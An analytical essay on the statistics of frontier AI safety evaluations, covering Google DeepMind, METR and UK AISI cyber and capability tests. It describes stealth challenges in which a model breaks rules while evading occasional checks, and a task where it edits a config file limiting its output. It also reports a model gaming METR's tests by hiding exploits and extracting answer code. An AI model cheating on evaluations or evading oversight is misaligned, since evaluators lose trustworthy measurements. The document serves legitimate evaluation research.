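Google DeepMind expected the original challenges to become too easy, so it built 13 harder ones that simulate complete attacks. A model might have to scout a network, exploit a vulnerability, map the systems behind it and then exploit a second vulnerability. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. Google DeepMind describes the results as preliminary but says they confirm that the model is below the CCL.

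An upper limit of 25% is weak support for that conclusion. The new challenges cover seven types of attack, and if success depended only on the type, the sample size would be seven and the upper limit 41%. If the model made 75 attempts at each challenge, treating the 975 failures as independent would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on its success rate per attempt. The failures can be treated that way only if all such challenges are equally hard.

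Counting only complete attacks also gives little warning of improvement. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model has a 20% chance of passing each, independently of the others. It completes the whole attack 0.16% of the time and has an 11% chance of doing so at least once in 75 attempts. If its chance at each stage doubles to 40%, that 11% rises to 86%. A modest improvement could turn a score near zero into a score near 13. Counting the stages completed would show the model's progress before it completes a whole attack.

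The CCL concerns help to attackers, so a model could reach it without being able to carry out an attack alone. A model that solves most of the bottleneck challenges might be a lot of help to a person who can handle the rest. Google DeepMind has its cybersecurity experts review the results before deciding whether a model has reached the CCL, and it applies a safety margin for uncertainty in its tests and threat models. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it treats the model as if it has. The text doesn't give the size of the safety margin, so a reader can't check whether a score of zero out of 13 is enough to rule the CCL out.

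The text doesn't give the cyber alert threshold as a number of challenges either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already reached an alert threshold for the same CCL under an earlier version of the framework. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*. All four models reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, even though the number of hard challenges solved nearly doubled across them, so the count is more informative than the classification once a model has passed the alert threshold.

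Failures can also come from broken test software. Google DeepMind spot-checked transcripts, partly by hand and partly with Gemini. Its automated checks covered 12 kinds of failure, including faulty tool calls and error messages from the test environment. These checks matter more for a score of zero than for a high score, because a broken challenge and one that is too hard for the model both go unsolved.

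### Stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind uses a second group of challenges to assess whether a model could undermine human control. In one stealth challenge, the model works as a customer support agent and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but has to avoid being caught by occasional checks. In one situational awareness challenge, the model has to notice that a configuration file limits the length of its output and edit the file. An earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges, with 50 attempts at each challenge.

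The interval for stealth runs from 0.6% to 81%, which rules out almost nothing about stealth tasks in general. But Google DeepMind's argument is closer to a claim about these particular tasks. The company argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to cause severe harm in the ways it considers most likely. As with Anthropic's virology tasks, reliable failure is good evidence only if the challenges are bottlenecks to causing harm, and error bars don't measure whether they are.

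Fifty attempts give a fairly precise success rate on each challenge, with a margin of error of at most 14 percentage points. However, the text doesn't state how well a model must do over those attempts to pass, and the "at least one success" rule appears only in the cyber methodology. Google DeepMind also refers to five stealth evaluations in one passage and four in another without explaining the difference, which matters in a suite this small.

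The charts give normalised scores for individual challenges, which are more informative than the totals. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the Gemini 2.5 models on a stealth challenge called Oversight Pattern and notably better on two situational awareness challenges. A count of passes can hide changes like these if no score crosses the pass mark.

### The error bars on other tests

Google DeepMind explains its error bars in the text only for RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks. Google DeepMind used five of the tasks and ran the model 24 times on each. For most tasks, it repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 runs at random, took the best score in each draw, and used the spread of those best scores as a 95% interval. The 16 two-hour runs represent a budget of 32 hours.

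The top of such an interval cannot exceed the best of the 24 runs. If the draws are with replacement, as in an ordinary bootstrap, about half of them include that best run, and the interval extends from roughly the fifth-best run to the best. The best of 16 new runs would have about a 40% chance of exceeding the upper end, because the best of all 40 runs is equally likely to be any of them. The bars therefore understate how well the model might do with another 32 hours. They also leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Neither problem is likely to change the conclusion, because Google DeepMind reports that the overall score was substantially below the alert threshold.

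Google DeepMind asked each multiple-choice biology and chemistry question several times with the answer choices shuffled, and reported the overall share of correct answers. It reported statistically significant gains on the LAB-Bench benchmark and no significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test. It doesn't explain in the text whether it treated repeated answers to the same question as independent when testing for significance.

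The manipulation study's sample was 610 people, of whom 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read flashcards instead. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the 421 were split evenly between the two models and about half of each group changed their behaviour, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a smaller increase in persuasiveness. The number of topics matters too, because people may be easier to persuade on some topics than others, but Google DeepMind doesn't give it in the text.

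## METR's time-horizon data and its shorter assessments

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models independently of their developers, has published some of the most and least detailed results in this field. It has released the outcomes of the individual runs behind its best-known measure, the time horizon. However, its statement on Mythos 5.1 names three tests but gives no scores.

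A model's time horizon is the length of software task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is relevant to whether a model could do AI research on its own, a capability that both Anthropic and OpenAI track in their risk frameworks. It doesn't directly measure hacking or weapons skills.

### From task lengths to a time horizon

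*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity are first timed doing the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human times and used an expert's value instead.

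The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to each model's results, which can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p(t) is the predicted success rate. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that rate is 50%. β sets how quickly the rate falls as tasks get longer.

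Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026. Its predicted success rate fell fairly slowly as tasks got longer, from 80% on tasks of about 70 minutes to about 40% on tasks of 24 hours. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can do everything a person could do in 12 hours, or that it can work unattended for that long.

METR groups similar tasks into families, which contain between one and 20 tasks each. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

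### Three rounds of resampling

METR calculates its 95% interval with a three-stage bootstrap. It resamples the task families, then the tasks within each chosen family, then the attempts at each chosen task. For each resample, it recalculates the weights and fits a new curve, which gives one horizon.

A small made-up example shows what each stage adds. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses the average success rate on six tasks of similar length instead of a fitted horizon.

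| Family | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| B | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| C | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The average is 50%. If an analyst redraws only the attempts, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, because only family B's results vary. Redrawing tasks and then attempts raises it to 18 points, because some samples contain more of the solved tasks and others more of the failed ones. Redrawing families first raises it to 24 points, because the two tasks in family A then enter or leave the sample together. One sample in 27 contains only family A, drawn three times, and averages 100%.

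With so few families, even 24 points is too low. The ordinary formula for the average of three family scores gives 29. METR has about 80 families, which makes this shortfall less than 1%. (Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends, allow for the same grouping with a formula.)

METR's three-stage resampling gives an interval for performance across a wider population of tasks, whereas resampling attempts alone would cover only performance on the fixed suite. METR's interval is wider, but it still assumes that the task families resemble a random sample of software work, and METR chose them without a rigid selection rule.

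### What more tasks bought

METR (2026) replaced its original suite in January 2026 with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15.

| | Original suite, 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 95% interval | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |

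The comparison doesn't include family counts, but Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families in the newer suite. The number of attempts is less clear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six runs per task and a total of about 1,000 runs, while the post on modelling assumptions gives "typically 8" runs per task. Six runs at each of the suite's 228 tasks would be 1,368, so the total may leave out the 66 very short tasks. Six runs at each of the other 162 would be 972.

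With the extra tasks, the interval for Opus 4.5 became about 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale, the natural scale for horizons. But models soon became too capable for the larger suite to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the estimates of how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses.

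The total of 228 tasks is also a poor guide to precision because, as *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, the tasks the model solves about half the time matter most. If the slope of the curve is known, the information in one run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. A run at a task with a 95% success rate therefore gives about a fifth as much information as a run at one with a 50% rate. Very few tasks are relevant for a model with a horizon above 16 hours. The Decoder counts five of 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements in that range are unreliable.

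The original suite had the same problem at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from only 14 samples. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks between two and four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve.

### Calculating an effective sample size

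METR has put its analysis code and data for both suites online. The original suite's data cover 33 models. The Time Horizon 1.1 data started with 14 models, and Nguyen and Fithian were able to use 26. Each row in their dataset is one run, with the model, the task, the run number, the outcome and the task's human time. The data also include each task's family. An outsider can calculate an effective sample size from these data alone, even though METR has kept about 85% of the tasks private.

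The first section of this reference explains how to calculate the effective sample size for an average success rate. For a time horizon, an analyst could run the bootstrap twice, once treating all runs as independent and once resampling in three stages, then multiply the number of runs by the ratio of the first variance to the second.

The intraclass correlation (ρ) can be estimated roughly without the files. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average success rate is then about 50%, and the total variance is 0.25. If the model had a 50% chance on every mixed task, the variance between tasks would be two thirds of 0.25, and ρ would be 0.67. If its chances on the mixed tasks were spread evenly from 0 to 1, ρ would be 0.78. A few tasks with perfect records probably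 had a true success rate slightly below 100%, and allowing for that with a smooth distribution gives a ρ of 0.70 to 0.74.

If the correlation between attempts at the same task (ρ) is 0.7, six attempts provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. If that held throughout the suite, the 972 runs on the longer tasks would be equivalent to about 216 independent runs, and fewer after allowing for task families. Doubling the attempts to 12 per task would narrow the interval by only about 2%, whereas it narrowed by 40% when the new tasks were added.

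METR also has some direct evidence of how much results vary between runs. When it moved to new test software, it remeasured five models on the original tasks. The horizon for Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 289 to 270 minutes, while the horizon for Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Across all five models, the changes imply that variation between runs accounts for about a sixth of the variance behind the published intervals. Five comparisons are too few to estimate that share precisely, and the change of software explains part of it, because GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the old system. The GPT-5 figures suggest a share of about 7%. METR notes that its intervals overstate the variation between runs, so it is not very reassuring that results on the new system fall inside the old intervals.

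Nguyen and Fithian's own statistical model also includes a correlation between runs, but it should be lower than ρ here because it covers only the correlation that remains after they estimate how hard each task is for AI models in general. In one of its alternative fits, METR similarly assumed a correlation of 0.1 among attempts at tasks of a given length. The GPT-5 figures suggest that this was far too low, though it would affect only that fit and not the published intervals, which come from the bootstrap.

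### Human times and the shape of the curve

The bootstrap treats the estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Errors this large probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are. One correction would cut the Opus 4.6 horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on the exact number.

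ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and found that the intervals widened by a modest 14%. Biases that affect many tasks in the same direction matter more. Accounting for failed human attempts, for example, raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time of horizons was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

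METR also found that fitting other reasonable curve shapes lowers the horizons of recent models by up to 35%. In one check, it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without a few failures on easy tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal ratios of task length mean equal gains in ability. In their analysis, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A confidence interval in hours can't show this difference in difficulty.

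Most of these alternatives keep the estimate within METR's interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. That view seems right for Opus 4.6, whose interval has an upper bound 12 times its lower bound.

### GPT-5.4 and the scoring of cheating

OpenAI's playbook cites two time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.4, roughly 13 hours and about 6. They differ only in how METR scored the runs in which the model exploited the scoring software. The lower estimate, which a news report by Smith gives as 5.7 hours, follows METR's standard rule of counting those runs as failures.

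The bootstrap can't capture this difference because it resamples outcomes that reviewers have already marked. Suppose a model passes 60% of its runs on a set of tasks, and half of those passes involve cheating. The success rate is 60% if cheating runs count as successes and 30% if they count as failures. More tasks and attempts would make both figures more precise but wouldn't close the gap between them, because they measure different things.

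METR can also make mistakes in spotting cheating. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then several people review them. METR could estimate how often this process misses a case by having a second team check a random sample of runs, and could include that error rate in an interval. It couldn't do the same for the choice of rule, because there is no true value to compare it with.

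METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR published three estimates for the model.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
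|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The interval in the first row excludes both of the other estimates. The upper limit in the second row is more than five years of full-time work, although no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. After discarding the runs, METR had no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

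It isn't obvious which rule suits a safety assessment. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. But counting it as failure can understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. Counting it as failure is therefore the less cautious choice when the claim is that a model is not dangerous. METR didn't treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

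Publishing all three estimates is probably the best an evaluator can do here. A count of the affected runs and tasks would also help, because 20 cheating runs on three long tasks would be a different problem from 20 spread across the whole suite.

### The statement on Mythos 5.1

METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 takes up about two pages in the September card. METR calls the work preliminary and says it relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. It also drew on its own earlier research into trends and on another source that it couldn't disclose.

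METR added three tests of its own choosing. In Sunlight, the model does open-ended research and writes a report. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) is a dataset for testing how well a model reasons about conceptual arguments.

METR reports the results only in words. Mythos 5.1 generally did better than public models, and its speedrun result was "markedly better" than those of Fable 5 and Opus 5. It remained below expert level on Sunlight and LMCA. METR doesn't give scores, error bars, the number of attempts per test or the number of items in LMCA. It also doesn't list the 212 benchmarks or their results. So a reader can't calculate an effective sample size for any part of the assessment, or tell how far below the experts the model was.

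The 212 scores overlap, like those behind Anthropic's capabilities index, and all of them came from the company whose model METR was assessing. METR's main conclusion was that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, largely because it lacked an expert's judgement. This conclusion depends on narrower evidence, since only two of the three tests, Sunlight and LMCA, bear on judgement, and METR describes Sunlight as a single task. The interview and Anthropic's own account of the model's weaknesses supported the same view.

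*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations of public models in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first of these results is stronger evidence if the staff looked at many designs than if they looked at only a few.

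Limited time is one likely reason for the short format. Anthropic gave METR access for ten business days, and a time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, including repairs to broken runs and the review for cheating. It would have taken most or all of the access period, and it might not have been worth doing because METR had already found the suite unreliable above 16 hours when it tested Mythos Preview, an older model. METR also says its purpose was to gather evidence about AI research skills, not to check whether the model complied with a particular threshold.

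The other reason is confidentiality, which METR has explained more fully elsewhere. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR considers it reasonable for developers to check for sensitive details and says the review didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

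The terms were different for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where Anthropic could redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, although they can't check it.

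METR used the undisclosed source to gain confidence in its upper limit on the model's capabilities, but the Mythos 5.1 statement describes that source only in a footnote. Confidentiality may explain why METR left out Anthropic's 212 scores. It is a weaker explanation for why METR left out the number of items, the number of attempts and the range of scores for the three tests it ran itself, because those details would be unlikely to help a rival developer.

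## The UK AI Security Institute's long cyber scenarios

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, publishes more numbers about its cybersecurity tests than METR did about Mythos 5.1. It usually reports the number of attempts and successes, and the budget. But its most realistic tests are single scenarios, and repeated attempts at one scenario are weak evidence of how a model would perform on another.

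AISI calls these scenarios cyber ranges. Each is a simulated computer network that a model has to take over without human help by completing a long chain of steps that depend on each other. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

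AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports both the number of attempts that completed the whole attack and the average number of steps completed per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

### Three completions in ten

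Three completions in ten attempts are compatible with a true completion rate from 7% to 65%. This exact interval is calculated the same way as the one for Google DeepMind's 11 of 12. The table adds later counts from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and, for a harder range called Zero Energy, from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Range | Full completions | Exact 95% interval |
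|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

AISI describes the newer version of Mythos Preview as stronger and takes this as a sign that capabilities can jump without a new model release. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of an improvement. If two equally capable versions completed nine of 20 runs between them, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

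The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range about operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). The older version failed there, but the April post doesn't give its number of attempts. If it made ten and the two versions were equally capable, a split of zero and three successes would occur about 21% of the time. Improvement on both ranges is better evidence than improvement on either alone, but ten runs per range are too few to establish that the newer version is more capable.

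### Steps within a run

Mythos Preview completed about 220 of the 320 steps in its ten attempts at the 32-step scenario. If a run stalls after step 18, the model has failed at one step and never reached the other 13. Treating each step as a trial would count all 14 as failures, and would give a 69% success rate with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

The run is the right unit for calculating uncertainty. Since three runs reached step 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Even if all seven stopped at the same step, the standard error of the ten-run average would be 2.2 steps, or nearly 7 percentage points. The 320 steps therefore provide no more information than about 46 independent ones, and only for estimating performance on this range.

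A few runs that get past a difficult stretch can raise the average a lot, which also helps explain the lead over Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished runs averaged only about two steps more than Opus 4.6, so the three finished runs account for about four steps of the six-step lead.

Readers also can't work out the number of completions from the average number of steps. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly complete The Last Ones on AISI's chart. An average of 31 steps over ten runs could mean that nine runs finished and one stopped at step 22, or that every run stopped one step short of full control. The difference matters to anyone defending a network, so it helps that AISI gave both the average and the number of completions for Mythos Preview.

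### One network at a time

Each interval in the table describes one model on one network. The range of 7% to 65% is for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, and it doesn't include uncertainty about how the model would do on other networks. For a claim about networks in general, the sample size is 1, as it was for Anthropic's RNA design task.

AISI draws a narrower conclusion: the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once it has access. One completed attack is enough to establish that. AISI also excludes its cyber ranges from its time-horizon estimates because it had only two ranges when it made the estimates.

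GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which is some evidence that networks differ a lot. A third network would therefore add more information than further attempts at either.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9 reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. If each such range takes five months, AISI is unlikely to build dozens of them.

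A setup error in the Zero Energy test also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. More runs wouldn't have averaged this out, because the error was in the network and affected every attempt. AISI disclosed the problem and plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside.

AISI also disclosed that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving it out seems right if the fault had nothing to do with the model's progress. Counting it as a failure would change the result to 11 of 12, and the lower end of the interval would drop from 72% to 62%.

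Because AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, it would be useful to know how many different routes the models found. If all 23 successful runs used the same weakness, they would resemble Anthropic's Firefox trials, in which nearly every success relied on the same two bugs. AISI says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, partly because the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. A single success can demonstrate that, but OpenAI's threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, and the 23 successes can't show that the models meet that part because they were all on one network.

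Failures on a long chain are even harder to generalise from. When the April version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that a plot of progress can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Starting some runs partway through the attack would help, because it would test the later steps even if the model couldn't complete the earlier ones.

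### Failures at a given budget

A run that hits its token or time limit is unfinished, and the model might have succeeded with a higher limit. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median solve time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the same model would have solved the scenario in none of its 12 runs, and with a limit of 15.4 hours it would have solved it in about six.

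A count of failures can't be interpreted without the budget. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Thesis9 reports only that the model failed every attempt, not how many attempts it made or the limit on each. Zero successes in three attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 71% at whatever budget AISI set, and zero in ten with a rate of up to 31%.

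Time and cost can also distinguish models with the same success rate. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median solve cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

For The Last Ones, AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, so readers can see how far a model had got at any budget up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. Its three completions in ten attempts therefore probably understate how often an attacker with a larger token budget would succeed, and the figure is also subject to sampling error.

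The number of runs changes along some of the chart's lines. Opus 4.5, for example, had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. AISI marks the change with a dashed line. A jump there could reflect which runs continued rather than the effect of the extra tokens.

The shading around each line runs from the worst run to the best, so it isn't a confidence interval. A new run would fall outside the range of 15 earlier runs about 12% of the time and outside the range of five about 33% of the time. The shading can therefore narrow past the dashed line just because there are fewer runs there.

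Runs with equal token budgets can also differ greatly in cost. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 for Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. If a model at DeepSeek's price had a 5% chance of completing a range in each run, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no completions in ten test runs, but an attacker who spent $85 would have a 97% chance of at least one success.

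### Many short challenges

AISI's other main cyber test is a suite of 96 short challenges, each testing a specific skill such as reverse engineering or breaking into a website. To compare newer models with older ones, AISI uses 70 of the challenges, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

That makes 350 attempts. If the intraclass correlation (ρ) is about 0.7, as METR's GPT-5 figures suggest for similar software tasks, the effective sample size is about 92, and the margin of error on a 50% success rate is about 10 percentage points. That is still imprecise, but it includes uncertainty from the choice of challenges, which can't be measured by running The Last Ones more times.

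The results for each difficulty level are less certain. The 70 challenges include 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 at apprentice level, 19 at practitioner level and eight at expert level. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, but it didn't give the number of tasks. If there were eight and ρ was again 0.7, the margin would be 27 points. It would still be 13 points if all 26 challenges outside the 70-task subset were also expert-level.

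It is hard to check whether two models perform similarly when they are tested on few tasks. AISI found that GLM-5.2, another downloadable model, performed comparably to Opus 4.6 at all four levels, which put it four months behind. The models attempted the same tasks, which helps, but a real difference could easily go undetected with only eight expert tasks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 looked more like Opus 4.5 and was nearly seven months behind. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them.

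AISI also uses its short challenges to estimate time horizons, as METR does for software. It measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, which it estimated at 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5. AISI states that this applies to other cyber tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite", which makes it a task-population estimate. The error bars are consistent with that claim because AISI resamples both tasks and runs to calculate them.

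The estimates for the newest models depend on six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Resampling those results cannot produce a failure on a long task, even though six out of six is compatible with the model reliably solving as few as 54% of such tasks. AISI reports very wide upper error bars for these models and warns that a larger sample of long tasks could move the estimates in either direction.

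The token limit affects these results too. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six long tasks under the limit, and on every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed the limit. AISI acknowledges that results under the limit understate what models can do. It keeps the limit to compare models over time, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon.

### HiBayES

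Researchers at AISI have published a method for this kind of data, in which attempts belong to tasks and tasks belong to wider groups. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, applied it to GAIA, the benchmark on which Mustahsan and colleagues later measured ρ. With 165 tasks and about ten attempts at each, they found that models usually solved a task every time or never. A model that gives every task the same success rate fits such data badly, so they let each task have its own. Leaving out their terms for difficulty and reasoning effort, the structure is

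$$k_j\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(m,\theta_j),\qquad \theta_j\sim\mathrm{Beta}\bigl(p\varphi,\,(1-p)\varphi\bigr).$$

Here $k_j$ is the number of successes in m attempts at task j, $\theta_j$ is that task's success rate, and p is the average success rate over tasks. The value of φ sets how closely the tasks' success rates cluster around p. In this simplified version, ρ is exactly $1/(1+\varphi)$, so fitting the model also estimates ρ, which determines the effective sample size.

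The method is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, which is a stated assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. It also uses results from other tasks when estimating the success rate on each one. If a model solves half of all attempts on average and solves one task five times out of five, its estimated success rate on that task is 96% when ρ is 0.7, because perfect records are common when tasks differ so much. The estimate falls to 67% when ρ is 0.09, because the perfect record was probably luck.

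The prior for φ in the GAIA analysis has a mean of 10, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.09, well below any value Mustahsan and colleagues measured on GAIA. Data from 165 tasks would easily outweigh this prior, but data from eight expert-level challenges might not, and the resulting interval could be too narrow. A single cyber range provides no information about variation between ranges, so any estimate of that variation would come entirely from the prior.

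Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely within the other's, a rule that also works badly with small samples. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview each completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so an analysis with the same prior for both would give identical intervals. The rule would count the models as equivalent, even though their true completion rates could be 15% and 50%. Showing equivalence requires a narrow interval for the difference between the models.

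It isn't clear how much AISI uses HiBayES in its public safety results. *HiBayES*, a summary on AISI's website, says that all the results in the paper come from public benchmarks. The posts on Mythos Preview, time horizons and open-weight models don't mention the method. The error bands on time horizons come from a bootstrap, which accounts for the same two levels (tasks and runs) but doesn't need a prior. A chart of ExploitBench results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI worked on with its US counterpart, has 95% confidence intervals, but the caption doesn't give the method used to calculate them.

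AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This should save money. But if the tool runs some tasks five times and others 50, a pooled success rate will give too much weight to the tasks with uncertain outcomes. Readers will need the number of attempts at each task to correct for this.

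## STREAM, a reporting checklist, and how three model reports scored

Each developer and evaluator covered so far chose for itself which counts to print. In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common list of what a system card should contain about each chemical or biological benchmark. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. McCaslin is independent, and the other seven authors work at METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Some of their colleagues at METR and SecureBio write the kind of report that would be graded against STREAM.

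The three lead authors each drafted their own extension of an earlier checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight authors. They merged the drafts and took comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then tried a near-final version on two published system cards, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover a test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the steps evaluators took to get the model's best performance, the scores, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement or a whole point for meeting the fuller one. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on all 28.

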